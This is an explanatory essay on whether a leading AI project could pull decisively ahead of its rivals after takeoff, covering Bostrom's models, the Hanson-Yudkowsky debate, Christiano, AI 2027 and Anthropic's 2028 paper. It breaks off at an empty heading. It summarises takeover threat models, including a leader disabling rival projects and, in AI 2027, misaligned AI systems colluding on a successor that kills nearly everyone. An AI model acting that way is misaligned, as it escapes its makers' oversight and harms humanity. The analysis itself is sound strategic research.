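# Whether one AI project pulls decisively ahead: capability gaps after takeoff

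## How many projects take off, and how close together they finish

AI systems may come to match people at general intellectual work and then far surpass them. If that happens, one company or state might get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future, or several might reach about the same level at about the same time, leaving none able to do so. People still discuss this question as the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and most of the vocabulary comes from that book.

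### Takeoff and its landmarks

A takeoff is AI's passage from roughly human-level to strongly superhuman ability. It begins at the human baseline, which Bostrom defines as the intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He fixes this level as of 2014, so the baseline doesn't move if people become more capable. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than all of present humanity combined, though a system may keep improving after that. A system may also cross these thresholds gradually, overtaking people at one task after another over a long period.

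Somewhere along the way a system may pass the crossover, the point past which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Bostrom writes the condition as

*O*(system) > *O*(project) + *O*(world)

where *O* stands for "optimization power", the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more capable. The three terms are the effort of the system itself, the effort of the people running the project, and whatever the rest of the world does that the project can use.

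The crossover matters to a race because it changes where the leader's progress comes from. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, observed that most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. That seems right for published research and for chips that anyone can buy, but less clearly right for the work of a project's own staff, which Bostrom's inequality counts as outside effort even though the project can keep it private. After the crossover, most of the leader's progress comes from a system that its followers do not have, unless they copy or steal it.

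### What the leader might win

In this literature, the most advanced project is the frontrunner and the projects behind it are followers. The frontrunner may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a more demanding definition, under which the holder can get the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. Under Bostrom's definition, a lead of a few months is decisive if the leader could use those months to make its control permanent, whereas the newer definition requires the leader to already be able to make its control last.

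A project's advantage is always relative to its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think many advocates of an AI race picture some level of capability that gives its owner dominance over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level down. They doubt this, and suggest that dominance may depend instead on the size of the gap, so that a project at level 30 could overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals only slightly behind it. On this view, a system that could overwhelm today's world might give its owner no such power by the time it arrives, because others would have something nearly as good. Projects are clustered when the differences in capability between them are too small to give any of them a decisive strategic advantage.

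If one project wins and uses its position to the full, the result could be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforced only a few background rules, or a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. Some of these could come about without a race, by agreement or by a slow convergence of values. A decisive technological lead is one of several routes to a singleton, and it works because the leader can stop the others from catching up.

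The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a world after takeoff in which several powers remain and none can dominate the rest.

### Time lag and capability gap

The frontrunner's lead over a follower can be measured as a time lag or as a capability gap. The time lag is how long the follower needs to reach the frontrunner's current level. The capability gap is how much more capable the frontrunner's system is than the follower's at a given moment.

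Suppose that a single number could express capability, and that a follower always trails the frontrunner by six months. If capability doubles once a year, the frontrunner's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable, because the frontrunner is six doublings ahead. At a steady rate of doubling the rule is

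capability ratio = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

and it has an awkward consequence for followers. A follower that halves its lag to three months, while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, ends up three doublings behind. Its rival's system is now 8 times as capable as its own, where it used to be 1.4 times. By the calendar the follower has been catching up.

No such number exists. Bostrom points out that even if someone could establish that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. The arithmetic shows how a fixed lag can turn into a growing gap, but not that a 64-fold gap, or any other, would be decisive.

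### Bostrom's first analysis: how many projects take off at once

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. If a takeoff is over in hours, days or weeks, almost certainly only one project goes through it at a time, because the first finishes before the next starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects could plausibly go through it together. All of them would gain enormously, but none would have an overwhelming lead at any point. If the takeoff is of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

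Two projects take off together only if the lag between them is shorter than the takeoff. Looking at past technology races, Bostrom judged that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. With a six-month lag, a three-week takeoff would end while the follower was still more than five months short of the human baseline, whereas in a twenty-year takeoff the follower would start when the leader still had nineteen and a half years to go. A takeoff of a year or so is about as long as the typical lag, so Bostrom leaves that case open.

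Not everyone uses the word "slow" as Bostrom does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, contrast his definition with that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who measures takeoff by economic growth. For Christiano, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. That would still be very fast by historical standards, and it is compatible with AI passing from human level to superintelligence in only a few years, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. The two measures can also give entirely different results if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before its products reach the economy. So someone who expects a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense does not necessarily expect many projects to take off side by side.

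There is no consensus on how long a takeoff would last. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects continuous, visible progress over years, and another that expects automated AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third camp expects persistent bottlenecks, with perhaps a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and development and AI that is superintelligent. If Bostrom's first analysis were complete, resolving this disagreement would nearly answer whether one project would dominate. A takeoff of weeks would involve one project, a takeoff of decades would involve several, and only the cases in between would need further argument.

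### His correction: how many finish close together

Bostrom wrote that the key question is how many projects come out of the takeoff so close in capability that none of them has a decisive strategic advantage. Counting the projects under way at the same time is not enough to answer this, because that count depends on the time lag between projects and the length of the takeoff. Dominance depends on the capability gap, which can widen while the lag stays the same. Bostrom illustrates this with two cyclists, the leader cresting a hill and speeding away down the far side. He also sketches a twelve-month takeoff in which a six-month lead proves decisive even though both projects are taking off at once.

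The two counts can therefore come apart, and they can do so in both directions.

| | No project can dominate | One project can dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Several take off together** | They advance at a similar, steady pace or copy one another, and finish clustered | Progress accelerates, and they finish far apart |
| **Only one takes off** | It has the best AI by far, but lacks the means to overpower everyone else | It finishes before any rival starts, and can keep them from starting |

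Bostrom's correction concerns the top right-hand cell. The bottom left-hand cell looks odder, since a project alone with strong superintelligence has, by definition, something intellectually more capable than the whole of present humanity. The project could still lack factories, soldiers or safety from attack. In Grace's reading group, Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose 1,000-fold, and that a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project would only have to overcome the parts of the world that could stand in its way, such as armies, rather than outproduce the whole world. Patell and Guest add that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a counterattack below a disastrous level,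 which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

The weight this cell deserves depends on how quickly a project can turn superior intelligence into material power. If a superintelligent system could design and build what it needed within weeks, the project might stay in this cell only briefly. If production and defence take years, rivals might have time to begin their own takeoffs.

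Projects that finish close together might not stay evenly matched. Bostrom imagines two projects that enter the takeoff a few days apart and both become superintelligent, with neither able to dominate. Research might by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so a few days could be long enough for the leader to develop a further breakthrough, in AI or in weapons, before its rival. He adds that this effect would vanish if the spread of technology between rivals, by espionage or otherwise, sped up as much as its development.

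### Having the advantage and using it

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it, so Bostrom treats the formation of a singleton as a separate question. His example is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to achieve a decisive military advantage, but did not use that position to take over the world. A world in which one power could dominate but chooses not to is not multipolar in the sense above, because the others stay independent only as long as the leader lets them.

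Patell and Guest have this situation in mind when they discuss "restraint", a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI systems made that easy. They are not confident that AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage at all, but they worry that a rival government might believe it could and might start a war to prevent it.

Whether a frontrunner has pulled away can also depend on whether one counts companies or states. Three companies in one country could be close to one another in capability while the country as a whole was far ahead of any other. A project may be a company, a government programme or an alliance, and the people who build a system need not be the people who control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building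 operators, but the US military and government made the decisions. Today companies appear to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, but governments may buy strategic capabilities from them or become more closely tied to them.

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what to expect. Some think progress will accelerate so sharply during a takeoff that the leader pulls away. Others think the projects will stay close together, with none getting far enough ahead to dominate the others. Still others think even a gradual takeoff can produce a decisive lead, most plausibly for a state or a bloc of states.

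## The case that an accelerating takeoff pulls the leader away

Bostrom's argument for one project pulling away also applies to takeoffs longer than days or weeks, including those long enough for several projects to be under way at once. It requires only that progress be slower at the start of the takeoff than near the end. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended a version with a far more abrupt takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

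Invented speeds can illustrate Bostrom's comparison with two cyclists. Suppose both climb a steep hill at 10 km/h, with the second 30 seconds, or about 83 metres, behind the first. Both go down the far side at 60 km/h. When the second reaches the top, the first has been descending for 30 seconds and is 500 metres ahead. The second is still only 30 seconds behind and has ridden just as well as the first.

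Distance along the road represents doublings of capability, and speed represents how quickly those doublings come. The gap widens only while one rider is descending and the other is still climbing. Once both are descending at 60 km/h, the gap stays at 500 metres. If the road levels out at the bottom, the leader slows first and the gap narrows again.

### A twelve-month takeoff with a six-month lead

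Bostrom supposes that a project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. He also supposes that one project begins six months before the next.

| Month | Frontrunner | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the human baseline | Six months short of the baseline |
| 6 | Three months short of the crossover | Reaches the human baseline |
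| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months short of the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | Three months past the end of its takeoff | Reaches the crossover |
| 18 | Six months past the end of its takeoff | Reaches strong superintelligence |

Both projects are taking off from month 6 to month 12, but the frontrunner finishes its takeoff three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the frontrunner would have a decisive strategic advantage and could make its control permanent by disabling the competing projects.

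The result depends on the size of the lead. With a lag of *L* months, the follower reaches the crossover in month 9 + *L*, while the frontrunner always finishes in month 12. If the lag is three months, the follower reaches the crossover just as the frontrunner finishes. If the lag is one month, the follower has been past the crossover for two months by then and needs only one more month to finish.

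The frontrunner is alone at the top for *L* months whatever the shape of the takeoff, because the follower finishes in month 12 + *L*. Acceleration leaves the follower further behind in capability during that time. With a six-month lead and steady progress, the follower would have made half of its capability gains by month 12, when the frontrunner finishes. In Bostrom's version, it has spent half of its takeoff on the slow stretch, and people still do most of the work on its system.

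The scenario doesn't specify capability levels, so it can't show that six months would be enough to disable a rival. Bostrom calls the scenario "a serious possibility" and argues for it mainly by explaining why takeoffs should start slowly and then speed up. Before the crossover, outside effort can grow as the approach shows promise, because researchers work harder and investors buy more computers, though some of the new effort will go to competitors. After the crossover, every gain in the system's ability adds to the effort going into the next gain.

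He also thought some improvements might be easy to make around the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb a great library in weeks. Developers have since captured most of that gain, because they train language models on vast amounts of internet text from the start. He also suggested buying more computers for a program that already worked, but acknowledged that this might fail if the first human-level system came from a large project already running on expensive supercomputers. The feedback after the crossover is therefore the stronger part of his case.

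### When the gap widens and when it shrinks

The cyclists illustrate a general rule about two projects on the same growth curve, one of them delayed. Let *I* be capability and *g* its growth rate, meaning the percentage by which capability rises each month. The logarithm of the ratio between the two projects then changes at the rate

d/d*t* ln(*I*(leader) ÷ *I*(follower)) = *g*(leader) − *g*(follower)

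So the ratio rises when the leader is growing faster in percentage terms, and falls when the follower is.

Under exponential growth, both projects' capability rises by the same percentage each month, however high it already is, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. Under superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises with capability, so the leader grows faster and the ratio rises. If the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises, the follower has the higher rate and the ratio falls. For example, if each project adds one unit of capability a month and the follower is six months behind, the leader is twice as capable when it is at 12 and the follower is at 6. When the leader is at 60 and the follower is at 54, the leader is only 11 per cent more capable.

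Writers on this subject often confuse the ratio between two projects' capabilities with the difference between them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. In the paper's account, once AI systems do the work of AI research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Under steady exponential growth, the difference grows but the ratio stays the same. Two projects with capabilities of 10 and 5 will later be at 20 and 10, then 40 and 20. The difference has grown from 5 to 20, but the leader is still twice as capable. The ratio increases only if growth is faster than exponential.

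Whether the best models are pulling away from cheaper ones also depends partly on how one values different levels of capability, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). The paper describes an earlier theoretical argument that cheap and expensive models converge in the long run on some common measures, including benchmarks whose scores follow an S-shaped curve. Because test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, a leader near the top will seem to be losing its lead even if its system is pulling away in ways the test does not measure.

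### Bostrom's growth model with a second project added

Bostrom offers a simple mathematical model of a takeoff, with only one project in it. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly the system resists further improvement. He supposes that outside effort is constant, at a level *c*, and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. Before the crossover this gives

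d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*

which is exponential growth. Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware and software together. At the crossover the system's own effort, which he sets equal to its capability, matches the outside effort. From then on both count:

d*I*/d*t* = *I* × (*c* + *I*)

The percentage growth rate is now *c* + *I*, which rises with capability, so growth is superexponential. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. The equation gives an infinite value at the end of month 18, and capability passes a thousand times its crossover level just before then.

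The equation has an exact solution. If *x* is capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and *t* is the number of months since then,

*x* = 2^(*t*/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(*t*/18))

Before the crossover, *x* is 2^(*t*/18). A second project can follow the same curve six months later. The ratios below are calculated from Bostrom's model and do not appear in his book.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
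|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3.85 | 1.70 | 2.26 |
| 17 | 25.5 | 3.23 | 7.9 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.83 | about 260 |

The lag is six months throughout. The ratio stays at 1.26 until the leader's crossover, as it must under the rule for exponential growth, and then rises.

Most of the widening comes very late. The leader goes from 1.26 to 2.26 times as capable as the follower in the first year after the crossover, and from about 8 to about 260 times as capable in the last month. Someone watching the two projects would see nothing dramatic for most of the takeoff, then have only weeks to react once the gap became obvious. Small leads also grow this way. If the follower is one month behind instead of six, the leader is 4 per cent more capable at its crossover and about 40 times more capable once it has grown a thousandfold.

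The enormous ratios are unreliable because they come late, when the curve is heading for infinity, and no real system could follow it there. Bostrom notes that his assumption about recalcitrance would break down as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. So the model gives fair support to the idea that a lead widens under accelerating growth, but very little to any particular figure for how wide it gets.

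It also simplifies by counting none of the system's own effort until the crossover, then all of it at once. If that effort counted from the beginning, the ratio at the leader's crossover would be 1.52 instead of 1.26. The figures from month 6 onwards would not change, because both projects have passed the crossover by then.

Bostrom gives a second version of the model, in which recalcitrance stays constant. Only the system's own capability then drives its growth, which is exponential, perhaps with a very short doubling time. Two projects growing this way would keep a constant ratio of capability. The leader would increase that ratio when it switched from slow growth to fast, but only until the follower made the same switch. The cyclists behave this way, and this version of the model may be the more realistic of the two.

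### What the argument assumes

This case requires growth to accelerate, which feedback alone doesn't guarantee. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for acceleration. It depends on how much faster algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, improves when it is already 1 per cent higher. If it improves less than 1 per cent faster, growth fizzles out. If it improves exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential, and if it improves more than that, growth accelerates without any increase in people or chips.

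Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They may make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which can help with the search. For progress to accelerate, the two effects must add up to more than 1 per cent. The first is usually far too weak by itself, so the help from AI has to make up the difference. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas become harder to find, and it takes more and more research to keep progress steady.

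The same test applies to Bostrom's equations. Before the crossover, a system 1 per cent more capable improves 1 per cent faster, which is the borderline case. Just after the crossover it improves 1.5 per cent faster, and the figure approaches 2 per cent as the system grows. This is because Bostrom assumes that improvement becomes easier as capability rises, the reverse of what has happened in most industries. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

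The acceleration may not last. Research could run short of human judgement, computing power for experiments, or good data, and any of these shortages would weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A burst of acceleration followed by a slowdown would first widen the gap between two projects and then narrow it. AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other things, so a project far ahead in designing AI would not necessarily be far ahead in designing weapons.

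For the leader to pull away, the acceleration also has to come from each project's own capability. In the earlier example, two projects are six months apart and double their capability once a year, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If a new kind of chip goes on sale to both on the same day and each begins to double every month, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the lag shrinks from six months to two weeks. If each project instead starts doubling monthly only when it reaches a certain level of capability, the follower speeds up six months after the leader and the ratio climbs to 64. Rapid progress across the whole industry is therefore weak evidence that anyone is pulling away, because the leader has to speed up through something its followers don't yet have.

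Real projects may not follow the same curve. Bostrom observes that some will have better staff or stumble on better ideas, and that a rival may need many months to switch to a superior approach even if it can see that the approach works. These differences could favour either side. A leader with more chips may extend its lead even without acceleration, and a follower with a better method may overtake a leader that has already passed the crossover.

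In both the twelve-month scenario and the model above, the follower copies nothing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how rivals might verify limits on AI development, includes copying in its model of a leader and a follower. Each project's research becomes ten times more productive over the takeoff as its AI improves, while copying closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month. The gap widens only while the leader's advantage in research speed exceeds what copying removes, and copying removes more as the gap grows. The leader can still pull away, but only if it keeps accelerating. If its advantage in speed levels off, the gap does too.

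### How a ceiling lets followers catch up

If AI capability has a ceiling, the leader reaches it first and stops, and the follower arrives one time lag later. Under Bostrom's curve, with a ceiling at a thousand times the crossover level, the leader is about 260 times as capable as a follower six months behind when it reaches the ceiling. Six months later they are equal. Almost all of the catching up happens at the end, because the follower has to pass through the slow part of the curve before the fast part. Five months after the leader stops, it is still about 40 times as capable as the follower.

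If the ceiling is four times the crossover level, the leader reaches it after about twelve months, when it is 2.3 times as capable as the follower, which is its largest lead. The leader is alone at the ceiling for six months in both cases, but here it has a much smaller advantage to use against its rival. Someone who expects a leader to win from a lead of a few months therefore has to believe both that capability can rise far above human level and that it will do so quickly.

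Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional account of a takeoff, includes a calculation of this effect. If ordinary researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI that made research a hundred times faster would reach the same limits in about 18 to 37 days. The leader would already be at those limits when a follower two months behind reached them.

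Once the leader has finished, it might use its extra time to find a new method with a higher ceiling. It would then start on that method before the follower had finished with the first, and the gap could open and close several times. Or the leader might use the time to stop its rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower keeps working after the leader has finished and reaches the same end point. In Bostrom's scenario, the leader prevents this. Whether the leader stops the follower matters more to the outcome than the shape of either curve.

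### Later versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in 2024. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Like Bostrom's scenario for projects, this depends on the explosion being rapid. Aschenbrenner also wanted to use the lead differently. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal that included a promise not to interfere in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits.

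*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how the gap might develop month by month. Its leading company is an invented American firm, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. The scenario measures AI's effect on research with a multiplier. At 10x, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten without AI's help.

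In early 2026, OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithms research is 1.5x. It reaches 4x in March 2027, 10x in June and 25x in August. By then DeepCent's lag has shrunk from six months to two, but its own multiplier is only 10x, OpenBrain's level in June. The gap in research progress has therefore grown. Six months at 1.5x equals nine months of ordinary research on algorithms, while two months at between 10x and 25x equals twenty to fifty months.

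In AI 2027, DeepCent gets within two months of OpenBrain only because Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. The theft narrows the gap while acceleration widens it. The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of acceleration, however, because OpenBrain also has more computing power. By August it has 20 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and DeepCent has 10 per cent, and the scenario attributes most of DeepCent's slower pace to this shortage. According to AI 2027, progress through 2027 could also plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. If it were slower, a two-month lag would mean a much smaller gap in capability.

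*AI 2027* has two endings, and the leader does not simply win in either. In the first, the United States turns down a pause because it is ahead, and DeepCent falls three months behind. The American system becomes far more capable than any human expert, while the Chinese one is only mildly superhuman. Both countries still build huge arsenals, and the two AI systems, neither of which has the goals its makers intended, agree on a joint successor that later kills nearly everyone. In the second ending, OpenBrain replaces its best system with a safer, weaker one and loses its lead within about two months. It regains a lead after the US government gives it other companies' computing power. By February 2028 the two multipliers are 200x and 150x, and a few months later the AI systems divide up the resources of space, with the American side getting the larger share.

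The scenario clearly reflects the belief that an accelerating takeoff could widen a lead. But the second-place project remains strong enough to bargain in both endings, and the leader loses a lead built over years in a single autumn when it slows down to make its system safer. A frontrunner can keep pulling away only if it is willing to use whatever its research produces without delay.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has made a related case about the United States and China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic went further in an earlier pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Amadori and colleagues cite both as statements of the dominance doctrine.

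Anthropic's fullest statement of this case is *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that does research would speed up this cycle. The paper says people will probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity".

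This argument differs from Bostrom's. His follower moves along the same curve as the leader but starts later. Anthropic wants to keep the follower on a slower curve by denying it chips, so that the time lag itself grows. Such a lead could widen even if progress never accelerated, but it would depend on export controls holding for years, and Anthropic, which is asking for those controls, competes with the Chinese developers they would restrict. The paper also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It describes a continuing contest in which a country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by adopting it faster in its economy and armed forces.

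How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's description of a bad outcome, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones in 2028, which Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck". But in Bostrom's twelve-month takeoff, a follower four months behind would not yet have reached the crossover when the leader reached strong superintelligence.

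## The case that no project gets far enough ahead

In Bostrom's scenario, the leader depends less and less on the rest of the world, until its AI does nearly all the work of improving itself. Many people who expect the projects to finish close together disagree. They think a leader will keep needing other people's ideas, money or both, and that its rivals will have access to much the same supply.

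### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson argued this case against Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on their shared blog, and again in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges; "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, but they disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

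Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which wants investors to fund tools for making better tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan. Hanson asked why anyone should find it more believable when the tools are AI.

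Hanson also gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart had the key insights decades early, but Hanson thought he lacked the thousands of small insights that accumulate only when a large community builds and uses a technology.

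Improvements in an economy often speed up other improvements, and the combined effect is usually steady exponential growth. Hanson counts only three times in the last few million years when growth sped up suddenly and stayed fast: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He thinks the gains were shared more equally each time. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained most from early industry, but the places that industrialised first needed one another's products, and others could imitate them. Three cases are limited evidence of a trend, and Hanson himself calls them a weak guide.

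Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead should be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if firms need one another's products, share technical standards or can see what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

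He argues that the gain from better tools depends on how much of a team's performance the tools account for. If they account for 5 per cent, making them 50 per cent better improves the team by 2.5 per cent, which may be too little to produce another round of improvements. If they account for half, the team improves by 25 per cent. Engelbart's software made it easier to move text around, but it didn't improve the brains that had to think of the text. An AI that improves its own thinking improves most of what produces the next improvement.

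The same calculation applies to a team that borrows most of its progress. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive gains it just 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore conceded much of Hanson's case about ordinary firms. While a firm's product depends on millions of engineers elsewhere, the firm can't get far ahead of the world by making its own engineers better. He expected this to change once a project could do those engineers' work on its own computers.

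An AI project might bring some of the world's work in-house, but probably not all of it. A participant in Grace's reading group compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders cannot see. Similarly, a company running millions of AI workers might contain something like Hanson's large community of builders and users. Those workers could share what they learned about software almost instantly, but they would probably still need the outside world for what people learn by running factories, treating patients or serving customers.

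Yudkowsky added that AI projects used little of one another's work, and compared them to species, which don't share genes with one another. Hanson answered that most successes in AI came from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions. He predicted that superintelligent systems would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and that clever architecture would add little. Today's models depend on enormous amounts of text and computing power, and this prediction has held up better than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement". But a company that owns the data centres can also keep what it learns in them to itself, so one project could still get far ahead even if Hanson is right about where the abilities come from.

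Hanson was sceptical partly because he took Yudkowsky to be predicting roughly sixty doublings of capability in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. Doubts about a one-week takeoff therefore do little to weaken Bostrom's twelve-month scenario.

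### Weaker versions come first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. By the time the best system arrived, rivals and governments would already have powerful AI.

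*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports this with a graph of British GDP, on which the Industrial Revolution appears as part of a smooth exponential curve. Many individual technologies have improved just as smoothly. Christiano does not treat the pattern as a law, and according to the essay, he gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

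Even if every strong system has a slightly weaker predecessor, the same project may own both. A company that keeps its intermediate systems private can improve in small steps while outsiders see one large jump. To stay close, rivals must either buy those systems or build their own in time. Christiano's argument about continuity therefore depends heavily on his view that projects will sell what they make.

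Progress can also be both continuous and extremely fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. If each AI system speeds up research on the next, new systems could arrive at ever shorter intervals, even if each is only slightly better than the last. In Bostrom's growth model, which has no jumps, the leader gains most of its advantage in the last month.

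Continuous progress gives rivals a warning. If weaker systems have already disrupted the economy, governments will not be surprised that stronger ones are coming, and they can spend money, pass laws or send spies before progress speeds up. The warning matters a great deal if rivals would otherwise not have known about the leading project, and much less if they are already working as fast as they can.

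### Outproducing the world

In Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. He therefore thought a billion-dollar project would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity.

World output was then around $80 trillion a year, so even that gain would bring the project only to $10 trillion, an eighth of the total. A project with a larger budget would need a proportionally smaller gain. With $100 billion a year, it would reach $10 trillion by becoming 100 times as productive. The reasoning still holds, but leading AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so the figure of 10,000 is out of date for them.

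Rivals must also lack the gain. If productivity rises in line with capability and the nearest follower is six months behind, capability must double about every two weeks to give the leader a 10,000-fold advantage, or about every four weeks to give it a 100-fold advantage.

Another participant objected that a project might need to control only a few sectors, such as the armies. It might also take wealth instead of making it, and a project that could steal faster than the world economy grew would eventually own most of what others produced. Christiano answered that war requires large investments in people and equipment, and that AI looks better suited to production. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to rob the world and get away with it. This is a good answer if the project is a company, but a poor one if it is a state that already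 has an army, and Christiano has accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

Members of the group also argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Sceptics pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried, the leaders they took hostage and the many local people who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could recruit human allies too. The conquests show that a group can take over a society that vastly outproduces it, but so many other causes contributed that they cannot show how much superior technology would achieve alone.

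Christiano described one exception to his argument, a sudden change in what different resources are worth. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if the ability to do AI research suddenly became most of what mattered. He thought this unlikely, partly because it would have to take the world by surprise. If investors saw it coming, they would bid up the price of that ability in advance, and the company would have to pay for its share. Such a surprise is harder to imagine now that many investors and governments are watching AI.

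### Selling and hoarding

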